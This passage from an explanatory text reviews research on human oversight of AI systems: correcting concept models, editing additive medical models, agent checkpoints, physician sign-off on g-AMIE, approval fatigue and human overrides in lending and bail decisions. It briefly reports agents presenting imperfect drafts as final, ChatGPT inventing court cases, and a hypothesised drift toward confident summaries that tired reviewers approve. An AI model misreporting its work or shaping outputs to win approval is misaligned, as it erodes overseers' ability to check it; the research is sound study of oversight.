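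The cost of annotation has left researchers with few good datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues examined 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the same dataset of bird photographs. Its annotators made mistakes and skipped some attributes. Correcting a bird's wing colour also has no clear practical use. Medical datasets have problems too. One set of chest X-rays leaves a finding blank when the original report did not mention it, so developers can't always tell whether the patient had it.

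Software can choose and label the concepts with less effort, but in the robot tests, corrections reduced the accuracy of nearly every model that relied on such labels. Experts could at least choose from the software's suggestions. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) describes a method that finds several sets of concepts, each of which predicts the outcome, and lets an expert pick the set that makes the most sense to her. In a test on patients' electronic records, the method found four of the five concepts that the researchers had defined in advance but had not given it.

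Cagliyan and colleagues use captions instead of a list of concepts. One model writes captions describing each image, and a second model classifies the image from the captions alone. An expert could correct a wrong description in ordinary words, and the researchers report that editing a caption changes the classification in predictable ways. They tested the method on everyday pictures such as food, flowers and birds, so it is unclear whether captions would capture the details that matter on a medical scan.

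A model loses less accuracy when its concepts cover what determines the answer. The ten knee concepts largely do, since radiologists use them to grade arthritis. On the bird photographs, Galliamov and colleagues' ordinary model was right 91.9 per cent of the time, and their best concept model 77.8 per cent. A hospital would need many useful corrections to close a gap of 14 percentage points. It should compare the ordinary model with the concept model as its own staff would use it, including the corrections they have time to make and the mistakes they introduce.

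### Editing the model itself

A radiologist who thinks the formula gives narrowing too little weight would have to correct every patient's grade separately. She would save time by changing the 0.6. This is easiest in an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

score = starting value + contribution of age + contribution of blood pressure + …

The credit scorecard described earlier works this way. Other additive models let a contribution follow a curve, so risk might stay flat until age 60 and then rise. If the inputs already have a clear meaning, as they do in many hospital and bank records, nobody has to label concepts first.

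In the best-known example, researchers in the 1990s wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of their models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

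A neural network had given the most accurate predictions, but the team decided not to use it because it might have contained other patterns of this kind that nobody could see. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model that also allowed some pairs of inputs to interact. This model showed asthma's contribution separately, so an expert could recognise it as dangerous and remove it.

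Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 to a patient's score and everything else about her contributes −2.0. The formula from the credit example, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the total of −2.5 into a 7.6 per cent predicted risk of death. Without the asthma contribution, the predicted risk is 11.9 per cent. If the hospital admits everyone above 10 per cent, it will admit her and others like her only once that contribution is removed.

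*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, an editor for such models that displays each contribution as a graph. A clinician can move or smooth part of a curve, or make it rise steadily. She can see how each change affects the model's accuracy and undo earlier edits. Doctors began using the tool to examine and repair models for pneumonia and sepsis. The formal evaluation, in which seven data scientists found it easy to use, did not measure whether doctors' edits improved care.

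An edit like this can affect thousands of patients, so a mistake does much more harm than a wrong correction to one X-ray. The edit can also miss part of the problem. If the records list inhaler prescriptions as well as asthma, the contribution for inhalers may include some of the misleading pattern, which would remain after the clinician removed the contribution for asthma.

Accuracy on past records is a poor guide to whether an edit is right. Removing the asthma contribution would make the pneumonia model less accurate on those records, because the patients with asthma in them died less often. The records also can't supply the correct value, since few of these patients went without intensive care.

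In the robot experiment, the test would have misled the developers in the opposite direction. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but false rule that having knees could never count against one of the two types. The model became more accurate before corrections because it no longer relied on a concept it could not predict reliably. But perfect corrections then improved its accuracy by only one or two percentage points, instead of about eight.

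A clinician who edits a model should record her reason as well as the change, so that colleagues can verify it. If her reason is that patients with asthma went straight to intensive care, for example, a colleague can check the admission records.

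## Reviewing work in stages

A checkpoint lets an expert step in on a single case while the work is still under way, whereas a clinician who edits a model's formula changes the result for every later patient. For example, the contract-reviewing agent described earlier could pause after fetching the firm's template, show it to the lawyer, and continue only after she approves it or chooses another.

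### How a checkpoint works

Developers first have to decide whether an agent should pause completely for review or keep working and hold back only the actions that it cannot undo, such as sending the mark-up to the other side. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Excel that can read a workbook but cannot change it until the user presses a button to carry out the plan.

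They also have to decide what the expert sees. The template's name won't help the lawyer much if the firm has two versions of it. She needs the version's date and the passage in the contract that led the agent to choose it.

In the Excel tool, users can add, remove, reorder and reword the steps of a plan. The prototype in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) also lets users comment on a selected part of a plan or restructure the plan at a high level.

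Finally, the software has to apply the change correctly. If the lawyer picks another template, the agent must redo every comparison that relied on the old one and leave the rest alone. Many agents can only start over from a new instruction. In the user study in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people using such an agent were reluctant to correct it because they feared it would redo everything and break the spreadsheet.

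The best place for a checkpoint depends on which mistakes the expert can see there:

| What the lawyer reviews | Mistake she can catch easily | Mistake she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The agent intends to use the wrong template | The agent will misread a clause |
| The list of differing clauses | The agent has misread a clause | The agent will word a change badly |
| The finished mark-up | The agent has worded a change badly | The agent used an outdated template |

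### Approving a plan before the work starts

*Magentic-UI* (2025), which presents a system for working alongside agents, argues for reviewing a plan first because it can reveal a misunderstanding early and because the user may be better than the agent at planning the task. But these benefits are hypotheses, and the plan the user reads is not the agent's internal representation of the task.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent took exactly one action for each main step of its plan, so if the plan put both transactions in one step, one of them might not be carried out. A user who noticed this could split the step in two.

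Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise the execution, some could do both, and the rest accepted whatever the agent did. Those who supervised saw each action before it happened. They could let it proceed, give feedback in words, or choose a different action and fill in its details.

User involvement helped repair imperfect plans and correct mistakes during execution, but on some tasks users made the plan worse. Taking part was mentally demanding and lowered users' confidence in their decisions. It also did not make them better at telling right results from wrong ones, possibly because a wrong plan can look plausible.

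The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Current models probably write better plans, so users would have fewer mistakes to fix, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. The tasks were personal errands, so the results apply only loosely to a bank employee who makes foreign-exchange transactions every day and knows what a correct plan looks like.

The Excel study used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tasks closer to office work. Its 24 participants, four of whom worked in finance and four in healthcare, built spreadsheets both with and without a planning stage. In the planning stage, the agent asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. If a user left a question unanswered, the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan.

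With the planning stage, participants spent less effort refining the result afterwards and rated the tool more highly as a collaborator and as support for creative work, but the finished workbooks were not notably different. These results suggest that planning changes when people explain what they want. Kumar and colleagues all work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.

Whether plan review saves time depends on how often plans are wrong. Suppose the lawyer needs 2 minutes to check a plan and 30 minutes to check a finished mark-up. If the agent would choose the wrong template for one contract in ten, and each mistake would force her to review a second mark-up, catching these mistakes early saves an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes per contract, or 1 minute after subtracting the time spent checking the plan. If the agent is wrong only once in 20 contracts, the saving falls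 to 1.5 minutes and the check takes more time than it saves. She might still want to check the plan, because she could miss a wrong template when reviewing the finished mark-up.

### Stopping partway

Because a good plan can still be carried out badly, the Excel tool lets users pause the work at a chosen step. Someone building a household budget could stop after step 4, check that the expense categories make sense, and then continue. This suits spreadsheets because a half-built spreadsheet, unlike many half-written programs, is already readable.

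The spreadsheet study mentioned above tested PISTA, a tool that lets users go back to a single step of the agent's work and change it. Their corrections were about half as long as those of people who had to write a new instruction to the ordinary agent (13 words against 27.6). They also felt more in control and saw the result as partly their own work. Shorter corrections save users effort, but a feeling of control is weaker evidence that the tool helps, since people can feel in control of a spreadsheet that contains a wrong formula.

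An agent also has to detect when it needs help. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study, found that some agents did not detect that they were stuck, or presented imperfect drafts as final. It recommends that agents hand over control after repeated failures, and that users be able to pause the work, stop it or return to an earlier version. A rollback cannot recall a sent email, so the checkpoint has to come before the email goes out.

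### Signing off a finished draft

Many professionals see an AI pipeline's output only when it is finished. In a small pilot, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant their own usual standard, and changed an estimated 8.3 per cent of the content. But they could not know in advance which parts needed changing, so they had to check everything. As drafts improve, more of this checking finds nothing to change, yet the physician remains responsible for the whole report.

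A lawyer who doesn't check an AI tool's research can end up citing cases that don't exist. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented six court decisions. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed the filing, but the colleague had not read the cases it cited. Both lawyers stood by the decisions even after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned whether they existed. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must act as gatekeepers for the accuracy of their filings.

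Courts have since dealt with many similar filings. Counting them can't show how often final review fails, because nobody records the invented citations that lawyers remove in time. The New York case shows how a signature can become a formality when one person does the research, another signs, and each relies on the other or on the software.

An earlier checkpoint could make this mistake much less likely. After the research step, software could look up every case in a legal database and reject any that it can't find. The lawyer would then read the remaining cases and decide whether each one supports the argument, which the look-up can't establish. The agent would draft using only the cases she approved. Because a language model might still add a case while drafting, the software would need to repeat the look-up at the end.

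### A consultation with a physician's sign-off

The most detailed test of a final checkpoint in medicine comes from Google. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted AMIE, a system that questions patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. In the new version, g-AMIE, a physician has to approve any individual advice before the patient receives it. The process works as follows:

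1. g-AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient.
2. Once it has enough information, g-AMIE summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to correct any mistakes and ends the conversation.
3. It writes a note with the four headings that doctors commonly use: what the patient reported, what someone observed or measured, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
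4. A physician opens the case later, at a time that suits her. She can edit every part of the note and the draft message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers designed the physician's screen with ten outpatient doctors, interviewing each for an hour. The screen shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right, so the physician can check a statement in the note against the patient's words. This arrangement meets most of the tests for a usable intervention point. However, the physician cannot ask the patient a quick question, and the process includes no later feedback on whether her change was right.

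In the trial, actors played out 60 invented cases in text consultations. Each actor played the same case with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold individual advice and write a note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and independent physicians judged the results.

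| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct, according to an automatic grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
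| Overall result after review rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. Because the two times come from different studies and doctors don't normally consult by typing, a hospital can't assume that it would save 40 per cent of an ordinary appointment. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than the human clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were much longer. In interviews, the physicians said the review took considerable effort.

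### What the physicians' edits achieved

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of 60 cases. The rating stayed the same in 43 cases and got worse in 13. Their edits to the plan tended to make the recommended tests less appropriate and the follow-up more appropriate.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this may be regression towards the mean, because a very good draft is more likely to get worse than better when someone changes it. The reviewers also had no training in the task. They and the independent judges may have had different purposes in mind, since doctors edit notes for patients, colleagues and billing departments.

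Some useful edits may not have affected the ratings. Reviewers added warnings about when to seek urgent care, shortened the notes, and corrected statements with no basis in the conversation. In one case, g-AMIE had overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Similar mistakes were about as common in the human clinicians' notes.

But the judges also found that in 43.3 per cent of the g-AMIE cases, the physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. So a good deal of review can be poor even when the acceptance rate is high. The trial gives little evidence that a physician's signature improves the diagnosis. It gives stronger evidence for the arrangement as a whole, in which g-AMIE did most of the work, because the combined result was better than when human clinicians did the first part.

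A hospital may want physicians to sign drafts mainly so that they catch rare, dangerous mistakes, and 60 cases are too few to test whether they do. If one draft in 200 contained such a mistake, a set of 60 would have about a 74 per cent chance (0.995⁶⁰) of containing none. To find out how many the physicians catch, researchers would have to plant mistakes in the drafts.

The researchers list other limits. The actors were not real patients, and the cases had known answers. The human clinicians were working under unfamiliar rules that suited software better than people, so the results are not a fair measure of their ability. A single judge decided whether each conversation contained individual advice, and three people who labelled earlier conversations for this agreed only 80 per cent of the time. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which paid for the study.

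### From actors to real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients directly about possible diagnoses, so the study did not test the sign-off step.

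A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or distressed. None of the seven supervisors had to stop one. In three cases they added or corrected something, such as when AMIE said a past operation was still to come. The safeguard was thorough, but a doctor who watches an entire conversation saves no time. The patients knew someone was watching, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints or emergencies.

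The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read them before the appointment. Staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, because AMIE was not connected to the patients' records. Some clinicians also disliked receiving the material outside their usual preparation time, because they had to review the same patient twice. Clinicians who had read it found it helpful in 75 per cent of cases.

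AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56 per cent of cases, and its full list included it in 90 per cent. The first figure is well below g-AMIE's 81.7 per cent with actors, although the studies used different versions of the system and different grading methods. Independent physicians rated AMIE's treatment plans, which neither patients nor clinicians saw, less practical and less cost-effective than the clinicians' plans. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the records and usually seeing AMIE's summary.

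The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether patients were better off. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health. A later post, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describes the trial as ongoing.

### Approval fatigue

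The physicians in the g-AMIE trial reviewed a limited number of cases and knew they were in a study. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day, every day, may behave differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements.

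They start by claiming that people have to supervise agents as the agents work. An agent can take a costly or irreversible step before anyone sees its output, and developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance. But the supervisor is usually also the user, who is trying to get her own task done. The agent's long records of its reasoning, tool use and changes of plan appear faster than she can read them. The agent also keeps asking for permission to continue. "Approval fatigue" sets in when she stops paying close attention to what she approves.

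Overloaded people also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They add that long use of automation can erode professional skill, leaving people less able to step in during the rare cases that matter most.

The most original part of the argument concerns training. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training on those approvals would make agents produce more such summaries and plans, which users would scrutinise even less. This could happen without anyone intending it. The g-AMIE trial shows why approval is a poor signal, since physicians accepted nearly all the messages, including many whose editing the judges found inappropriate.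 The full loop is still a hypothesis for deployed agents.

### Fewer and better checks

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent at a bank makes 200 requests a day and a compliance officer has an hour to review them, which gives her 18 seconds for each. If the bank lets the agent carry out routine actions alone and sends her only the 20 most consequential requests, she has three minutes for each. Safety then depends on the bank's list of routine actions, because she will never see a dangerous request that the list classes as harmless.

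Mitchell and colleagues also recommend grouping related actions so that she can judge them together, and having software do any check that needs no judgement. The legal citation look-up described above is one such check.

Other remedies deliberately make approval harder. The officer might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. In the g-AMIE process, a physician could read the conversation and write down her own likely diagnosis before opening the note. That might keep her from simply accepting the draft, but it would use up some of the time the system saves. These steps work best on a small number of important decisions, because answering 200 such questions a day would also become tiring.

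Employers can also measure how well people review. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. A more direct test is to plant known errors. If a bank planted 20 in its loan applications and an officer caught 14, her estimated detection rate would be 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 85 per cent. An employer would need many planted errors to tell whether a drop in her detection rate came from fatigue or chance, and software must remove any she misses before they take effect.

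Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better. They also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to targets that reward the number of approvals. Cigna's monthly scorecard of cases cleared was one such target.

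The paper does not test these measures together, and some of them are new proposals. Earlier research supports several of the others, but mostly in systems simpler than agents. Users may also dislike the designs that make them think harder, which gives vendors a reason not to offer those designs.

### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. The second argument is weaker, because a physician who reviews the same kind of note for a year could well learn where it tends to go wrong, if someone tells her which of her decisions were mistaken.

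A second objection is that better explanations and records would be enough. The reply is that these help, but a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and a wrong one can increase her trust. No improvement to the screen will help a reviewer whose employer gives her ten seconds per case. The Boston study supports this in a small way, because the clinicians who missed the summary needed it earlier, and a clearer one would not have helped them.

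The last objection is that sufficiently well-aligned systems will not need human checks. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that current rules still require oversight, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make matters worse. Their reply is persuasive for agents that can move money or delete files, but less so for a narrow task in which the reviewer's edits rarely improve the system's drafts, as happened with g-AMIE's diagnoses. In that case, a hospital might do better to have physicians check the urgent-care warnings and follow-up every time, and reopen the diagnosis only when they can point to something in the conversation that the note left out.

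## Adjusting and overriding a recommendation

An override can reverse a system's recommendation or only adjust a figure in it, such as a credit limit. When people correct a system that is usually right, they risk making its output worse. In the g-AMIE trial, physicians' edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better. Lenders and courts have allowed overrides for long enough that researchers can compare large numbers of them with their outcomes.

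### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing 1,000 loan applications and is wrong about 100 of them. A loan officer overrides 80 of the recommendations. Each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error:

errors = 100 − correct overrides + mistaken overrides

If 50 of the overrides are correct and 30 are mistaken, errors fall from 100 to 80. If only 30 are correct and 50 are mistaken, errors rise to 120. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if the officer is right more than half the time.

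Overriding recommendations without adding errors overall is hard because the model is wrong in only one case in ten. An officer who overrode 80 cases at random would be right about 8 of them and leave 164 errors. To break even, she would have to be right about 40 of the 80, five times as many as by chance. The task gets harder as the model improves. If the model were wrong about only 20 applications, an officer who overrode 80, including all 20 mistakes, would leave 60 errors, three times as many as the model made alone.

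The break-even point moves when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. For example, a default might cost the bank $10,000, while refusing a good borrower might cost it $2,000 in lost profit.

| The officer's 80 overrides | Correct | Mistaken | Total errors | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She approves people the model would refuse | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 × $2,000 − 30 × $10,000 = −$200,000 |
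| She refuses people the model would approve | 30 | 50 | 120 | 30 × $10,000 − 50 × $2,000 = +$200,000 |

In the first case she reduces the errors but loses money, and in the second she does the opposite. The share of overrides that must be correct is:

break-even share = cost of a mistaken override ÷ (cost of a mistaken override + gain from a correct one)

This is 10,000 ÷ 12,000, or 83 per cent, for approvals and 2,000 ÷ 12,000, or 17 per cent, for refusals. These figures are based only on the bank's losses, and a borrower whom the officer wrongly refuses may lose far more than $2,000.

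When the recommendation is an amount, an expert can adjust it in the right direction and still make it worse by changing it too much. If the model recommends a credit limit of $10,000 and the best limit would be $14,000, raising it to $12,000 helps, but raising it to $20,000 increases the error from $4,000 to $6,000.

### A slider for credit limits

The trade-credit experiment described earlier tested adjustments of this kind. Costello and colleagues studied 428 companies that sold on credit to nearly 500,000 customers. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies received a slider that started in the middle, at the model's recommended limit. Lenders could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive", and were instructed to do so if they had their own information about the customer. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

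Many companies required a credit report with a recommended limit before they approved a sale on credit. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report, so a lender could use her own judgement and still have the required document.

The researchers measured how far each loan was from the model's recommendation. A loan of $15,000 against a recommendation of $10,000 would be a deviation of 50 per cent. Both groups started with an average deviation of about 51 per cent. After the slider appeared, the deviation rose by about 18 percentage points more in the group that had it. Lenders in that group made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores, but did not lend more in total.

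Over the next two months, the share of loans that customers failed to pay on time fell 13 per cent more at companies with the slider. Their customers' average credit score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by two to three points more. But the effect on credit risk depended on the customer:

| Customers | Credit outcomes with the slider, compared with no slider |
|---|---|
| Private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence | Better |
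| Private firms with social media accounts | No clear difference |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | No clear difference |
| Customers with many competing suppliers | Worse |

There was apparently enough data available to the model about a private firm with a social media account that the lender had little to add. With the most opaque firms, a lender who spoke to the customer regularly could have information that the model lacked.

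The slider group's orders rose 68 per cent more than the other group's. The researchers had order figures only for each lender as a whole, so they could not check whether the extra orders came from the customers that suppliers competed for. The figures also relied largely on customers' own projections.

The experiment has other limits. The system did not save the lenders' adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. They did not register the customer groups in advance, although an automated search for the groups with the largest changes in lending picked out similar ones. One of the researchers sat on the advisory board of the company that made the model. The figures here come from an October 2019 draft. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version, reports the same overall pattern of lower credit risk and higher sales, with stronger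 effects for customers without social media accounts and in competitive markets.

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, accepts that lending changed but questions the explanation. Lenders in both groups could already depart from the model, and often did, so the slider may only have reminded them that they could. If they had been using knowledge gathered over years, the changes should have been largest for long-standing customers. Sutherland notes that they were nearly three times as large for newer customers, and that they also appeared larger for public companies than for private ones.

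Costello and colleagues answer the point about newer customers by citing lenders, who said they investigate a customer thoroughly at the start, when the model has few past transactions to learn from. The difference between public and private companies was not statistically significant in their draft. The disagreement matters for design because an employer must change its rules if its lenders lack permission, but only needs to remind them if they have forgotten they have it. However, a reminder on every screen may also encourage people to adjust limits for customers they know nothing special about.

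### Loan officers with a meeting and a target

Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the small-business lender in Zhejiang could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and its AI model was refusing too many applicants. The company therefore brought people back into its lending decisions. The model now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends a decision, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

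Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the model's recommendations would have earned. The officers did better than the model on 52 per cent of the loans, but on average their decisions reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent, because they lost more on the other loans than they gained on these. The model had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the approved loans, so the officers overrode it in most of these cases. The company wanted more lending, so it may have been willing to accept a small loss per loan.

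Results for individual loans differed widely from the averages. Officers wrote comments on their decisions, and the researchers searched these comments for facts that a database would probably miss, such as whether the family would support the borrower, why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit, or whether an existing client had recommended the applicant. Officers added more value when their comments contained such facts, especially when they approved someone the model would have refused.

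They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who had brought in the application. They also added less when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. Complicated applications, unfamiliar industries, the busiest hours and the half-hour before dinner had a similar effect.

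Most of these effects were modest. The use of such information, for example, was associated with a change of 3 to 13 per cent of a standard deviation in the officers' contribution. When Chen and colleagues analysed all the factors together, complexity and fatigue accounted for 38 per cent of the explanatory power, incentives and connections for 14 per cent, and officers' additional information for 10 per cent.

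On 1 July 2024 the company began explicitly counting the default rate on officers' past loans in their performance reviews. Afterwards, additional information added more value and most of the incentive problems did less harm. But better incentives did not make up for a heavy workload. Complexity and fatigue did more harm than before, perhaps because officers now had more to think about.

The study has no randomised comparison. Its data include only approved loans, so it can't measure how well officers did when they refused someone the model would have accepted.

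### Seeing the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) gives more direct evidence about when people should disagree with an algorithm. In this field experiment on loan applications, human evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and either saw or did not see the reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

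The algorithm was already very accurate, so the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it. Their disagreements became more selective because they could notice when the reasons conflicted with each other. For example, if the algorithm recommends refusing a loan but lists a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors, the evaluator has a specific reason to look again. The corrections were mostly approvals of good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, and they did not significantly increase risky approvals.

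Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Wang and colleagues also found that general differences between how people and the algorithm decide led to more disagreement, but not more useful disagreement. A bank that hires officers because they think differently from its model may get more overrides without getting more useful ones.

Reasons can also have the opposite effect. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) examines knowledge that people have but the AI cannot observe, such as a private conversation with a client. As its title indicates, people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more and used this knowledge less. Both results could hold if a contradictory explanation helps an expert find a mistake while a coherent one persuades her to ignore her own information. An officer might avoid the second effect by recording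 her own view first, as suggested earlier for people who approve an agent's actions.

Developers can also change the recommendation itself. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested several algorithms on a hiring task. One gave the advice that would work best if people always followed it, while others accounted for how people would respond. Participants did better with the second kind, and often correctly overrode it when assessing engineering candidates. A simple version worked better than the one that was best in theory. The experiment shows that the model that is most accurate on its own may not be the best one for a person to work with. It lasted about twelve minutes, so it doesn't establish how recruiters would behave after months with the same tool.

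### A car lender and a savings bank

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares an automated system at a large US car lender with human underwriters, the employees who decide whether and on what terms to lend. The company randomly assigned about 2 million applications to one or the other, which led to some 140,000 loans. The system's loans were 10.2 per cent (2.7 percentage points) more profitable than the underwriters' and 6.8 per cent (1.6 percentage points) less likely to default. Morse (2024), in *AI Innovation for Credit*, quotes the 10.2 and 6.8 per cent figures from the version of the paper published in 2024.

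Nobody in this experiment overrode a recommendation, so it can't show what the underwriters would have added to the system's decisions. It does suggest how discretion can go wrong. The lender restricted lending to high-risk borrowers if they wanted more than 125 per cent of the car's value, and it competed with other lenders for each loan. An underwriter who wanted to win the business could offer a risky borrower a low rate by keeping the loan just under the limit. Among loans just below 125 per cent, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for the system's loans than for the underwriters'.

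The system's advantage was also larger on complex loans. A complicated application doesn't in itself give a person information that the software lacks, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the slider experiment. The trade lenders dealt with the same customers repeatedly and could learn about their plans, whereas an underwriter who has to interpret a thin credit file may just be more likely to make mistakes.

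Changing a recommendation can also affect the person who receives it. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. A model produced investment advice, and bankers had the final say. The bankers changed the type of advice considerably, but its average quality stayed about the same.

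The researchers then gave customers money to invest. Each customer made a first choice, received advice from the AI alone or from a banker working with the AI, and could then revise the choice. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially on riskier investments. A third group received the bankers' advice without being told that AI was involved, and followed it about as closely. The customers therefore don't seem to have believed that a banker and an AI would catch each other's mistakes. A further online experiment suggested that they followed the advice more closely because they felt emotional trust in the banker.

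Customers earned more by following the advice because it was good. Bad advice would probably have done more harm with the banker's name attached. A bank could also use a person's name to make customers trust advice the person had barely reviewed, just as a doctor's signature can make a denied insurance claim look like a medical decision.

### Judges and risk scores

In the United States, judges often decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and many states give them an algorithm's prediction of whether the person will miss court or commit another offence. A judge can ignore the prediction, but it is hard to measure whether she was right to, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

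In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods for this problem. They used pretrial decisions made in one city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The summary reports that when judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most chose no better than chance. The other 10 per cent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

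*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an attempt to explain the difference between the better judges and the others. Researchers collected details from case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, a pretrial officer's recommendation and whether the defendant was homeless. Adding these details made the better judges' decisions easier to predict and the other judges' decisions harder to predict. The better judges may have been using relevant facts consistently, while the others may have been responding to something else.

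A court would need a great deal of data before it could safely give override powers only to its best judges. Suppose a judge makes 40 overrides and 24 are right. Her success rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 74 per cent, so she may be no better than chance. With 400 overrides and the same success rate, the interval would be about 55 to 65 per cent. A bank has the same problem when it ranks its loan officers.

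Judges also have reasons to follow a recommendation that are unrelated to its accuracy. Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that in borderline cases a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright attributes the effect to a recommendation reducing a judge's liability for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. If the judge overrides that recommendation and detains someone harmless, the mistake may never come to light.

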